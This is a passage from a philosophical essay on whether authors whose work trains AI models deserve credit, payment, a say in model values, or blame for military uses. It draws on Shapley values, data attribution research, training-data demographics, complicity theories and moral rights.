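Shelly Kagan gives a different answer in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens after every 25 he sells. Most purchases don't affect his orders, but every 25th triggers one. A customer who buys a chicken without knowing how many he has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25, so her expected effect is one chicken. A model might similarly improve in steps, with each novel having a tiny chance of triggering the next improvement. The novelist could then claim the expected value of her book. But if the developer already has far more novels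 than the model needs, another one has almost no chance of triggering an improvement, and its expected value is again close to zero.

Julia Nefsky doubts that all such cases contain a sharp step. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argues that an act can help bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it. Roughly, the act can help if, when it is done, the result might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. A pint helps while the cart might run short, but not once it is overflowing. By this test, many books probably helped when developers didn't know whether they could gather enough good text, while one more thriller may not help now. Her account therefore gives authors a reasonable basis for saying they helped make a model. Like Parfit, though, she is mainly concerned with people's reasons for acting, which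 leaves open what a person who helped may ask for in return.

Voting is the most encouraging comparison for authors. One ballot hardly ever decides a national election, yet citizens still have the right to vote, so a tiny effect doesn't rule out having a say. But citizens have that right because they live under the laws, and authors would need a comparable reason to have a say in a model's values.

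Pretraining also differs from the philosophers' cases, in which many people each do something small, because a single developer does something large that affects many people. If a bank takes a penny from each of 100 million accounts, it has taken $1 million, and the fact that no customer noticed is no excuse. The customers have a good joint claim to their money, but each is owed only a penny, and the claim doesn't entitle any of them to a seat on the bank's board.

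### Dividing the value of a joint product

A work's marginal contribution is the difference it makes to remove that work and leave everything else the same. If many works can replace one another, this measure gives each of them almost nothing, however much they achieve together. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that avoids the problem. Imagine that the parties join a project one at a time, and credit each party with the value it adds on arrival. Its Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order. If there are m parties, party i gets

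φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

Here S is a group that could have joined before i, |S| is the number of parties in it, and V is the value a group can produce. The sum runs over every group that doesn't include i. According to *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), the rule is attractive because it distributes the whole value, treats equivalent contributors equally, gives nothing to a party that never adds anything, and gives results that add up across tasks.

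Suppose a developer has two interchangeable novels by different authors. Its model is worth 1 if the developer has at least one of the novels, and 0 otherwise. Removing either novel leaves the model's value at 1, so each novel's marginal contribution is zero.

The three parties can join in six orders. In the two where the developer joins first, the next author to join makes the model possible and gets the credit. In the other four, at least one novel is already available when the developer joins, so the developer gets the credit. Each author's Shapley value is therefore 1/6, and the developer's is 4/6, or 2/3.

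With n interchangeable novels, any one of which is enough, the developer gets no credit only when it joins first. This happens in 1/(n + 1) of the possible orders, so the authors share that fraction of the credit. If the authors act as one bloc that supplies all the novels or none, there are two parties who need each other, so each gets half. If the authors act separately but the model needs every novel, the last party to join gets the credit. All n + 1 parties are equally likely to be last, so the authors together get n/(n + 1).

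| Situation | Authors' joint share | With 2 novels | With 1,000 novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one novel is enough, and authors act separately | 1/(n + 1) | 33% | 0.1% |
| Any one novel is enough, and authors act as a bloc | 1/2 | 50% | 50% |
| The model needs every novel | n/(n + 1) | 67% | 99.9% |

The model is worth the same in every row, but the authors' share depends on how easily the developer can replace one book with another and on whether authors can withhold their books as a group.

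The bloc can also easily lose its half. If one novelist stays outside the bloc and her book is a full substitute for the rest, the developer again has two interchangeable suppliers, and the bloc's share falls from 1/2 to 1/6. If out-of-copyright novels would do just as well, the developer doesn't need any living author, and living authors get nothing.

Real training data lies between these extremes. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) suggest that a second fiction dataset may be worth less if the training data already includes one. A novel's Shapley value could therefore change whenever the developer buys other data.

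The Shapley rule divides value, not authority, whatever the shares turn out to be. *Compensation Design* (2026) describes proposals to pay copyright owners and other data providers according to their Shapley values, which is a natural use of the rule. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) instead treats the finished model's behaviour as the value to divide among collections of preference data used in post-training. That could show which collection contributed most to a behaviour, but it wouldn't give the people who supplied the collection a right to change that behaviour.

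Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik adapted the formula in 1954 to measure power in committees. But they started from a committee whose rules already set who could vote, so their index can't be used to decide who ought to have a vote.

### What researchers can measure

The philosophical replies and the Shapley example assume that one novel makes no noticeable difference. Researchers can check this directly with an ablation, in which they train a model with and without the novel and compare the results. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) notes that repeatedly retraining large language models costs so much that researchers also rely on indirect tests.

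One of Meta's expert witnesses said that a single book changed a model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06 per cent, which was no different from noise. In an April 2025 blog post discussing the figure, Nick Vincent, who studies the value of training data, agreed with another researcher's warning that such results depend on the model's size, how long it is trained and how much results vary between runs.

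A limit of 0.06 per cent is also far too coarse to measure one book's contribution. If each of the nearly 200,000 books in Books3 contributed that much, their contributions would add up to 120 times the model's entire performance. The figure shows only that the test couldn't detect one book's effect. That effect may well be negligible, but a benchmark of general skills could also miss a change in how a model writes dialogue.

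Data Shapley, which applies Shapley's rule to training data, takes even more computation, because calculating it exactly requires valuing every possible subset of the sources. Twenty sources have over a million subsets. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* estimates these values from 64 random orders of the sources, using stand-in models to reduce the computation. In-Run Data Shapley approximates the values during training itself. Sampling orders seems practical for a few large collections, such as publishers' catalogues, but much less so for millions of separate books.

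Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. They estimate how a model's answer would change if one training document had counted for slightly more or less. The score for a document d and an answer q is

∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

L measures the model's prediction error, and each ∇L is a list of numbers showing how that error responds to small changes in the model's parameters. H adjusts for how the parameters interact. A document gets a high score if training on it would push the model towards the answer in question. But these scores can be unreliable. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

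When many works teach a model the same thing, each is easier to replace. Each is also harder to trace, according to a test by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. They then checked how many of those documents several attribution methods could find. When one document taught each fact, a method called TRAK found about 90 per cent of the documents, and EK-FAC, a form of influence function, found 70 per cent. When 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, TRAK found under 10 per cent and EK-FAC 45 per cent.

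Yu and colleagues found that the evidence usually lay in a few words, and that the standard methods lost it by averaging over the whole document. These methods also missed evidence because a word the model predicts confidently has almost no effect on the usual calculation. Correcting both problems raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. But the tests used short invented facts, and tracing a novelist's influence on a model's idea of tact would be much harder.

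Wührl and colleagues describe attribution for language models as "still largely unsolved", partly because commercial developers don't disclose their training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of attribution is to explain why some examples influenced a model, which falls far short of calculating accurately what each author is owed. Wührl and colleagues also discuss a simpler option, which is to acknowledge every work a developer used, regardless of its effect on the model. That could support a claim to credit or a flat fee, and it would require good records but not better attribution methods.

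Single works probably matter most when they have few substitutes. Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, discusses a test on 12,916 books in which models had to fill in a missing name in a short passage. A book's inclusion in Books3 improved the results by about 21 to 23 per cent for GPT models and 7 to 9 per cent for Claude, Gemini and a large Llama model, but had no detectable effect for a small Llama model. The gains were larger for less popular books, perhaps because the web contains fewer reviews and summaries of them.

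Popular books can leave a much stronger trace overall. According to Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter*, the 70-billion-parameter version of that model had memorised 42 per cent of the book, but only 0.13 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. But a model that never trained on a copy of Harry Potter would still learn about its characters from the rest of the web, while one that never trained on an obscure novel might learn nothing about it.

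Small amounts of text can sometimes alter a model's behaviour. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that one copy of a mathematics test in the pretraining data measurably changed small models' results on that test.

The objection is therefore weakest for authors with a rare style or subject. Someone who wrote the only detailed account of a local boatbuilding tradition may be almost indispensable when a user asks about those boats. She has a good case for credit, and perhaps payment, for the answer. But her book matters no more than anyone else's to how the model talks to a frightened patient.

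### Who forms the group

Vincent himself objects that the 0.06 per cent figure matters only if every author acts alone. One could equally treat all the world's creators as a single coalition and credit them with all of a model's performance. He finds both assumptions unrealistic and would rather measure the contributions of economic sectors, firms and interest groups. He thinks no purely technical method can determine the right group size for a market or a lawsuit, because the right size depends on how well creators can organise and bargain. At present most can't do so. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined 24 major data deals and found that only seven paid the original creators, because deals with individuals are smaller than AI companies will consider.

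This is a sensible way to choose a group for bargaining. It works less well for deciding who has a moral claim, because having no union doesn't mean fan fiction writers contribute less than screenwriters.

Parfit answered that the people who together produce an effect are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. That works for the two gunmen, but it doesn't identify a single group of novelists. Suppose a model needs 300,000 of a million available novels to write good dialogue. Removing any 700,001 of them would leave too few, so countless different groups of novelists fit his definition. The model might also have learned to write good dialogue from screenplays, even without enough novels.

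One novel's contribution is so small that it weakens its author's individual claim, but authors may still have a collective claim if they can explain who belongs to the group and why. That is difficult because a developer could probably replace the work of a small group, such as crime writers, with other sources. A group large enough to be indispensable would include much of everyone who has ever written online, and its members would agree on very little about how a model should behave.

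## Whom would training-data authors represent?

Even a group that included everyone who has ever written online would be a poor sample of humanity. If developers gave people a say in a model's values in proportion to how much they contributed, most of it would go to people who publish a lot online in English. About two billion people are offline, and many others read the web without adding to it. A model may still advise these people, or help a bank or clinic make decisions about them.

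### Who writes the training data

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly publishes copies of a large part of the web. In its July 2026 crawl, English was the main language of 40.6 per cent of pages and Arabic of 0.7 per cent, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). Common Crawl also sorts pages by the ending of their web address. In 2026, European endings such as .de accounted for 29.7 per cent of pages and African ones for 0.6 per cent, although Africa has about twice as many people as Europe. This comparison is rough because another 45 per cent of pages have .com or .net addresses and could come from anywhere.

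Web pages rarely record their authors' age, sex or income, so the evidence about who wrote them comes from particular sites, and much of it is old. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that women made up 15 per cent of its contributors in 2020. About 92 per cent of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2022 survey of programmers were men. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for Reddit from 2016, when 71 per cent of users were male, 59 per cent were aged 18 to 29, 43 per cent were liberal and 19 per cent were conservative. Reddit's users may well have changed since then.

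Early analyses of the book dataset Books3 found that its most common authors were American and British, especially writers of romance, mysteries and children's books. Gururangan and colleagues also cite a 2020 study that found Black people made up 5 per cent of the American book industry, though that figure describes people who work in publishing, not authors.

A small share of websites can supply most of the documents in a dataset. OpenWebText was built to imitate the training text of OpenAI's GPT-2, which came from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. One per cent of the web domains in OpenWebText supplied 75 per cent of its documents, led by the BBC and The Guardian.

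### Quality filters

Before training, developers filter out spam and other text they consider poor, which can make the skew worse.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3. They trained it to distinguish Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText from random web pages, then used it to score new text by how closely it resembled the first group. They ran it on articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Newspapers from larger schools, and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, tended to score higher. Articles about presidential elections also scored higher than articles about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score. The filter's scores did not match ratings of news sources' accuracy or the judgement of literary prize juries. The newspapers weren't a random sample, but this is good evidence that a filter can favour the well-off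 without any developer intending it.

Researchers have since found similar problems in newer collections. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 sets of pretraining text for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. In one set it appeared in only 0.007 per cent of documents. Most of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans. Even the small amount they found overstates its speakers' contribution, because some of the text came from companies' social media accounts and some seemed to be by people who don't speak it.

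Filters against offensive text can also remove more text about some groups of people than about others. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied sentences flagged by at least one of four filters. A list of sexual words flagged 77 per cent of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49 per cent of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two students who reviewed a sample of the flagged sentences would have kept 88.5 per cent of them. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that filters were most likely to remove sentences mentioning women.

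A developer therefore partly decides who its contributors are. If contributors got a vote, the developer could change who votes by adjusting a data filter, perhaps without realizing it.

### A hundred seats

Suppose a developer sets up an assembly of 100 people to advise on its constitution and gives each language seats in proportion to its share of web pages. The table uses the shares of Common Crawl pages and of the world's speakers that Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) report in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*.

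| Language | Share of pages | Seats | Share of the world's speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 42 | 18.5% |
| Russian | 6.5% | 6 | 3.1% |
| German | 5.7% | 6 | 1.6% |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 6 | 14.3% |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 6 | 1.5% |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 4 | 6.8% |
| French | 4.4% | 4 | 3.8% |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 1 | 4.1% |
| All others | 25.0% | 25 | See below |

The speaker figures appear to include second-language speakers, so they overlap and can't be added up for the last row. English gets more than twice its share, while Chinese gets less than half and Arabic about a quarter. Smaller languages can do much worse. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) report that Czech, with about 10 million speakers, has a slightly larger share of pages than Indonesian, with 200 million. Nepali has 32 million speakers, but the assembly would need nearly 1,900 seats for Nepali to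 get one.

Some of these seats would have no obvious human author to fill them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI had written or edited text on 24 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl. Other pages come from governments. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media supply 5.3 per cent of the Arabic pages in FineWeb-2, a large multilingual collection, and between 5 and 18 per cent of the pages in several languages with little text online.

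Counting pages also leaves out people who work on post-training. Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya. Of these, 51 said they had worked directly for OpenAI, and 33 had checked users' preferences. Such work may affect a model's values more than most web pages do, but counting pages would give these workers no credit for it.

If the developer instead gave every contributor an equal chance of a seat, someone who posted once on a forum would count for as much as a novelist with 40 books. Nobody has a list of all contributors, so we can't calculate the result for a whole training set, but Wikipedia counts both its articles and its active editors.

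Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026) report in *Wikipedia at 25* that about 7 million of Wikipedia's 66 million articles are in English. If 100 seats were divided among languages by number of articles, English would get about 11. Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, would get about 9, largely because a Swedish linguist wrote a program that creates articles in it. If each active user instead had an equal chance of a seat, English would get about 45, because 45 per cent of active users edit the English edition, and Cebuano would get very few. Women would get about 15 if their share of editors is still what it was in 2020.

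Counting people therefore takes power away from bots and the most prolific writers, but it doesn't make the group much more representative of the public. On Wikipedia, it makes English even more dominant. Anyone who has never published anything is excluded under either rule.

### How much the skew matters

One reply is that a group can deserve a hearing without resembling the public. Governments consult doctors' associations about hospitals, although doctors are richer and better educated than their patients. These associations represent doctors, who know about medicine and have interests of their own. Authors could similarly advise on quotation or the imitation of living writers. The case for consulting them is weaker on how a model should weigh privacy against safety, where a crime writer, for example, has no special knowledge. Members of a doctors' association can also vote out its leaders,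 while most contributors to training data belong to no such body. The Authors Guild can speak for its members, but not for people who answer questions on Stack Overflow.

It also matters how much power the contributors would have. If ten of the 100 seats went to contributors and were divided among languages by page share, and the other 90 were divided by number of speakers worldwide, English would get about 21 seats, compared with 18 or 19 if all 100 were divided by speakers. An unrepresentative group of ten could still decide a close vote, so the arrangement is safer if the assembly only advises or needs a large majority. Limiting contributors' power is a good answer to the worry about skew, but it doesn't explain why those ten seats should go to contributors instead of, say, nurses.

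Defenders of contributors can also point out that almost any large group of contributors would have a wider range of backgrounds than the small group of Anthropic employees who wrote most of Claude's constitution. This is a reason to bring in outsiders, but a weak reason to choose them from the training data, because a developer can get wider views in other ways. Anthropic has already experimented with consulting the public, and a random sample can include people who have never written anything online.

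Finally, organisers could correct some of the skew by weighting contributors or choosing them at random within each language. To match the speaker figures in the table, an Arabic page would have to count for about 13 times as much as an English one. This would help Arabic-speaking authors, but it would also magnify the influence of Arabic state media unless the organisers excluded institutions. Common Crawl is trying to improve the collection itself by asking volunteers for web addresses in other languages. Vaughan, one of its engineers, reports that 67 people have helped add over 4,700 addresses. The crawler can follow links from these pages to others, but the addresses are still a small start for a collection of billions of pages.

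Weighting also weakens the argument from contribution. An Arabic-speaking author would get extra weight because millions of other people speak Arabic, most of whom contributed little or nothing. She would partly represent them, although they never chose her. The more closely the organisers match the assembly to the public, the less her seat depends on her own contribution.

### Dead authors, heirs and publishers

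Many contributors are dead. Jane Austen's novels are free to copy and very likely in most large training sets, but few people would want her represented in decisions about a model's values. If contribution alone earned a say, leaving her out would be hard to justify, since she supplied as much text as many living novelists. Her exclusion makes more sense if a say is meant to protect people who can still be helped or harmed, or to make use of judgement they can still exercise.

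More recent authors often have heirs. In Britain and the European Union, copyright generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so an heir can inherit a payment claim along with it. A voice claim is harder to pass on, because an author's children don't inherit her judgement, just as they don't inherit her vote. The rights can also pass outside the family. Netflix bought the Roald Dahl Story Company in 2021, so if a voice claim went with the rights to Dahl's books, Netflix would hold it.

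Living authors can have a similar problem with publishers and employers, who often own the copyright in their work. If seats went to copyright holders, a large publisher could control hundreds of them, and a programmer's seat might belong to her employer. A publisher can reasonably negotiate a price when the contract gives it that right, but a novelist who signs a publishing contract doesn't authorise the publisher to speak for her on how a model should talk to a frightened patient. Authors would have to choose their own representatives, regardless of who collects the fees.

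### Contributors and the people a model affects

A contributor's claim depends on what they supplied, but someone who has never written anything could still have a claim because of how the model affects them. Many people could make both claims, and the interests of contributors and affected people will often coincide. On Wikipedia, 45 per cent of active users edit in English and 49 per cent of page views go to English articles, so editors resemble readers at least in language.

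Allocating seats by the amount of text people contributed would tend to give the least influence to speakers of the languages that models handle worst, who have the most reason to want changes. Burkert and colleagues tested more than 50 models by having them translate English sentences into 29 other languages and back. Translation quality closely followed a language's share of Common Crawl, with a correlation of 0.86 on a logarithmic scale, although newer models are narrowing the gap between languages.

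The claims can also conflict over particular rules. Some academic authors surveyed by the MIT Press wanted publishers to withhold their work from AI developers that couldn't credit it. A farmer in Nepal with a diseased crop would probably rather have an uncredited answer than none. Or suppose a journalist reported a man's conviction for a minor theft. Twenty years later, she wants a model to repeat her story and credit her, while he wants it to omit the conviction when an employer asks about him. She contributed the article and he didn't, but it would be wrong to let that settle the question, because he could lose a job.

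A contributor has a better case when a rule concerns her own work. A living novelist has more at stake than almost anyone else in whether a model will write a new thriller in her style, and a developer should give her views extra weight. But the reason is that the imitation could harm her, and she would have much the same complaint if the model had never trained on her books and had learned her style from long reviews.

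## Does training make authors complicit in what a model does?

A contributor may object to how people use a model even if it doesn't affect her income or her own work. Suppose a pacifist poet published a collection in 2009 and put some of the poems on her website. Years later, a developer trained a model on them without telling her, then licensed the model to a military, which uses it to choose targets. She has lost no sales, and nobody is imitating her style. But she believes the developer has made her a participant in killing, and she thinks this entitles her to object to the military's use of the model as well as to the copying of her poems. A journalist might feel the same about a model that writes propaganda, or an illustrator about one that replaces her colleagues.

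Militaries use language models. Anthropic won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude during the 2026 strikes on Iran to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Craig Jones, who lectures on war and conflict, told Fortune (2026) that AI has greatly shortened the time between identifying a target and destroying it.

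Complicity is involvement in somebody else's wrongdoing, so the poet can be complicit only if the military did something wrong, not merely something she disapproves of. Pacifists think all killing in war is wrong, but many people would disagree about a particular strike. The illustrator has a similar difficulty, because a company can harm people by replacing them without wronging them. For the sake of argument, assume that the poet is right about the strikes.

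### Taking part on purpose

The philosopher Christopher Kutz developed a leading account of complicity in *Complicity* (2000). One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which 8,000 airmen flew in 1,000 planes. The blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* points out that just as many people would have died if one plane had not flown. Each airman could therefore say that he made no difference, much as a developer can say that one novel made no difference to its model. Kutz holds the airmen accountable anyway, because each intentionally took part. Under his principle, quoted in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer 2018), a person is accountable for what a group does together "independently of the actual difference" that person makes.

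On this view, the poet can't clear herself by pointing out how little her poems affected the model. Her better defence is that she had no "participatory intention", which Kutz requires for complicity and which means an intention to do her part in something a group is doing. If two friends plan a picnic and one buys wine while the other buys cheese, each has this intention. The poet wrote for her readers and didn't intend to help anyone build a model, let alone bomb a city, so she did not participate.

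Kutz applies the test strictly to employees. He imagines an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that his company puts some of them into land mines. He also imagines Miriam, a university researcher with pacifist leanings. The US Defense Department funds her laboratory's research on technology that is likely to end up in weapons. Miriam says that she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the project the department is funding. The poet's work differs from Miriam's because it makes sense without the developer.

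Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology, since some people can deceive themselves about their jobs without discomfort. She would ask whether a person's description of their role is coherent, given the aims and rules of the institution they work in. That wouldn't change the answer for the poet, who has no role at the developer or in the military. It might matter to a contractor who grades a model's answers and knows the company is preparing it for military use.

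### Contributing knowingly

Kutz deals separately with people who help others do wrong without meaning to promote the wrong. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin think such help is enough for complicity. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their book, they define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. In the book (2013), they criticise Kutz for blurring the difference between contributing and participating. A householder who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door, for example, contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop.

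This account does not blame the poet, even though it is easier to contribute than to participate. Lepora and Goodin blame a contributor only if she acted voluntarily, knew or should have known that she was contributing, and knew or should have known that the other person's act was wrong. "Should have known" covers only things she could have found out, and nobody publishing poems in 2009 could have found out that a military would one day use a language model trained on those poems.

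A summary of the theory, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, puts it as a formula:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the person's responsibility for contributing, B is how bad the wrong is, C is the size of her contribution, and S is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. In 2009 the poet's R is zero, so her blame is zero however terrible the strikes are. Even with full knowledge, she would never share the military's purpose, so S would be zero and her blame would be just R × B × C.

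The poet's contribution, C, would be tiny. C depends on how essential the contribution was, how close it came to the wrong and whether she could undo it, among other things. The developer didn't need her poems, and post-training, a contract and an officer's decision all come between the poems and a strike. Only her inability to remove the poems from the model counts against her. Lepora and Goodin also hold that an act which could never affect the outcome isn't complicity at all, so in their theory, unlike Kutz's, the smallness of a contribution can excuse the contributor.

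The case for the poet's complicity is stronger if she puts new poems online today, knowing that developers collect text from the web and that militaries use some of their models. She arguably meets all three conditions, so Lepora and Goodin would probably say that she has "a case to answer". She can answer it easily, because developers take the poems against her wishes and the poems have almost no effect. Her alternative is to stop publishing, which would silence a pacifist and keep only a few hundred words from a model.

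### Signing a licence

If the poet licenses her poems to a developer she knows has military customers, she can no longer say that she was unwilling or unaware. Lepora and Goodin discuss a donor who signs a cheque, foreseeing that the recipient will buy weapons and kill people. The donor intends only to sign the cheque, but that is enough to make him or her complicit.

Kutz's answer is less clear. By signing, the poet may have agreed to do her part in making a model, but that doesn't establish that she took part in the strikes. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would expand Kutz's principle to blame people who knowingly participate in a collective wrong even if they make no causal difference, which makes the poet's signature harder to excuse.

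The table applies the two main accounts to four versions of her story.

| What the poet does | Kutz | Lepora and Goodin |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes poems in 2009 | She doesn't participate | No blame, because she couldn't have known |
| Publishes online now, knowing that developers may take the poems | She doesn't participate | A case to answer, but an easy one |
| Licenses poems to a developer with military customers | She arguably helps make the model, but doesn't take part in the strikes | Complicit to a small degree, if the poems could have any effect |
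| Licenses poems for a model that she knows is meant to choose targets | She probably participates | Complicit, with a small contribution but a much weaker excuse |

Even a complicit author may have acted rightly overall. She might need the money, or the same model might help doctors. Lepora and Goodin accept that the good a contribution does can sometimes justify contributing to a wrong, but they think people should admit the wrong instead of pleading good intentions. An author whose publisher licensed her book without asking has a much simpler defence, because she didn't choose to contribute.

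Authors who cooperate with AI companies can already attract blame. *Authors face backlash for participation in 2022 Google AI study* (Miller, 2026) reports on thirteen authors who joined a little-known Google project. On Lepora and Goodin's account, it would be unfair to blame these authors for uses of AI they couldn't have foreseen in 2022.

### What the poet can say if she isn't to blame

The poet may still have been wronged. Immanuel Kant held that we must not treat people merely as means to our own ends. The developer used the poet's work without asking whether she shared its purposes, and the military contract plausibly makes this worse, just as it seems worse to take a Quaker's cart to carry ammunition than to carry hay. But her complaint is still that the developer didn't ask, and so gave her no chance to refuse.

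She may also feel that the strikes have stained her. In *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, Mellema (2016) distinguishes an accomplice's responsibility for a wrong from the taint that another person's wrongdoing can leave. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel a kind of regret that a bystander wouldn't, and we would think less of him if he didn't. The poet's connection to the strikes is far weaker than the driver's to the child, but her feeling isn't absurd.

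Gardner, a legal philosopher, describes a part of morality that concerns a person's own participation when she can't change the outcome. This gives the poet a sensible reason to want her poems out of future models, even if removing them would save nobody. It may also explain why some creative workers don't want their names attached to a model's output.

*Silence as complicity and action as silence* argues that silence can make people complicit even when they don't mean to support anything, so the poet has some reason to protest once she knows about the strikes, especially if people listen to her. It is harder to believe that all the millions of contributors have a strong duty to protest because of their work. American taxpayers paid for the missiles, which is a larger contribution than a few poems, but their say over the war comes from being citizens.

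### Creators who objected to the purpose

The large organised protests by authors have mostly been about copying and income. In March 2026, about 10,000 authors, including Kazuo Ishiguro and Richard Osman, put their names to an otherwise empty book called *Don't Steal This Book*. According to The News International's *'Blank Book' revolt*, the book's organiser, the composer Ed Newton-Rex, said that generative AI robs people of their livelihoods by competing with them. The Authors Guild's *Unsealed Briefs in Authors' Case v. Microsoft/OpenAI* (2026) likewise accuses the companies of piracy and of putting authors out of work. Ishiguro's own livelihood is presumably secure, so some of these authors are objecting to what models do to their colleagues, but they demand that developers get permission and pay.

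Objections to military and government uses are easier to find in related disputes. In 2019 the programmer Seth Vargo took down free software he had written after learning that Chef, a company that relied on it, had a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Chef restored the code from a copy, but within days it announced that it wouldn't renew the contract. Unlike the poet, Vargo had some leverage, because Chef's customers were still downloading his code.

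In 2025 several bands, including Deerhoof, removed their music from Spotify because its chief executive, Daniel Ek, had invested in Helsing, a German company that makes military AI. They objected to what streaming might help finance, rather than to a model trained on their songs.

In the best-known protest against military AI, thousands of Google employees in 2018 opposed the company's work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. They resembled Kutz's engineer much more than the poet, since they worked for the company. Google decided not to renew the contract, but employees don't always have so much influence. Kyi and colleagues cite a study in which software engineers couldn't resolve their ethical concerns because they lacked power over their own work.

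These examples show that creators and programmers sometimes care about what their work is used for, as well as about pay. But they are weak evidence that many contributors object to military use of models trained on their work. Individual writers may well have objected to Claude's reported use in Iran, but the large campaigns by authors were about other issues.

### Readers nobody chose

The writer Ian Bogost found his books in Books3 and didn't mind. *Publishing A Book Means No Longer Having Control Over How Others Feel*, a Techdirt article, quotes his argument at length. He argues that readers have always used books in ways their authors never planned, without asking, as when his mother recommended one of his to the man who trims her trees. Meta may be an unappealing reader, he writes, but "who am I to say what my work is good for?" He thinks complaining about this unexpected use would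 undermine all the others. Erik Davis's first reaction was similar. In *Techgnostic Times* (2023), he calls finding his book *Techgnosis* in the collection "terribly charming", although he had more complicated feelings about AI.

Techdirt agrees with Bogost and adds that an author may denounce people who misuse a book but can't control what they do with it. A bigot can borrow a history of immigration from a library and use it to write a hateful speech. The historian isn't complicit in the speech, and she has no right to decide who borrows the book. By the same reasoning, it is hard to see why a poet whose work trained a model should have a right to decide who uses the model.

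A Techdirt reader objected that this argument assumes, without proving it, that a machine processing a book is no different from a person reading it. The bigot makes up his own mind about what he reads, while the developer copies whole books as material for a product that it sells. A library also can't stop thousands of readers from misusing what they learn, but one company can refuse to sell its model to a military, so the poet can complain to someone who could do something about it.

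These differences make the developer more responsible for a model's uses than a library is for its readers' speeches. They don't make the poet more responsible, because other people's decisions separate her poems from the strikes, just as the bigot's decision separates the history book from his speech. They also don't give her special authority, since people who have never published anything can ask the company to refuse military work too. Bogost's view even offers her some comfort, because if she couldn't choose how others used her poems, she isn't answerable for their choices.

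### Refusing, setting conditions or joining in

Worries about complicity give the poet a good reason to refuse to let developers train on her poems, because refusing keeps them out of future models. Her case for being allowed to refuse is particularly strong if a developer asks her to contribute, since knowingly agreeing could make her complicit.

A poet who wants to license her work, but not for war, has good reason to demand a contract term that excludes military customers. Enforcing it could be difficult, because even if the contract were breached, she would probably have much less power than a president to stop the military from using a model. Olson reports that hours before the strikes on Iran, after a dispute with Anthropic, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, but the model was so deeply built into the Pentagon's systems that replacing it would take months.

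Complicity is a poor argument for giving a poet whose work trained a model a say in its values. If she joined a panel on the model's rules and the other members outvoted her on military use, her poems would still have been used to train the model. She would also have intentionally joined a group that governs it, so she would be closer to Kutz's definition of a participant than she was as a poet. The panel might not control the rules that matter to her, because a specialised military model could fall outside the developer's constitution.

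Other contributors could use the same argument to demand the opposite rule. A novelist with a daughter in the army might think it wrong for a developer to refuse to help protect her daughter, and might not want her novels in that developer's model. The novelist and the poet could both withdraw their work, but the developer couldn't follow both of their wishes about whether the model helps the army.

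## Does the moral right of integrity reach AI training and use?

Copyright law in many countries gives authors a right of integrity, which looks closer to what the pacifist poet wants than payment or a chance to refuse. It lets an author object when others treat her work in a way that harms her honour or reputation, even if she has sold the copyright. If this right covers AI training, the poet might be able to object to a military model without showing that she lost money.

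### Moral rights and economic rights

The right of integrity is one of an author's moral rights, which courts can enforce despite the name. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Authors, Attribution, and Integrity* describes moral rights as noneconomic and personal to the author. Economic rights let her earn money from her work, for example by charging a publisher for permission to print it.

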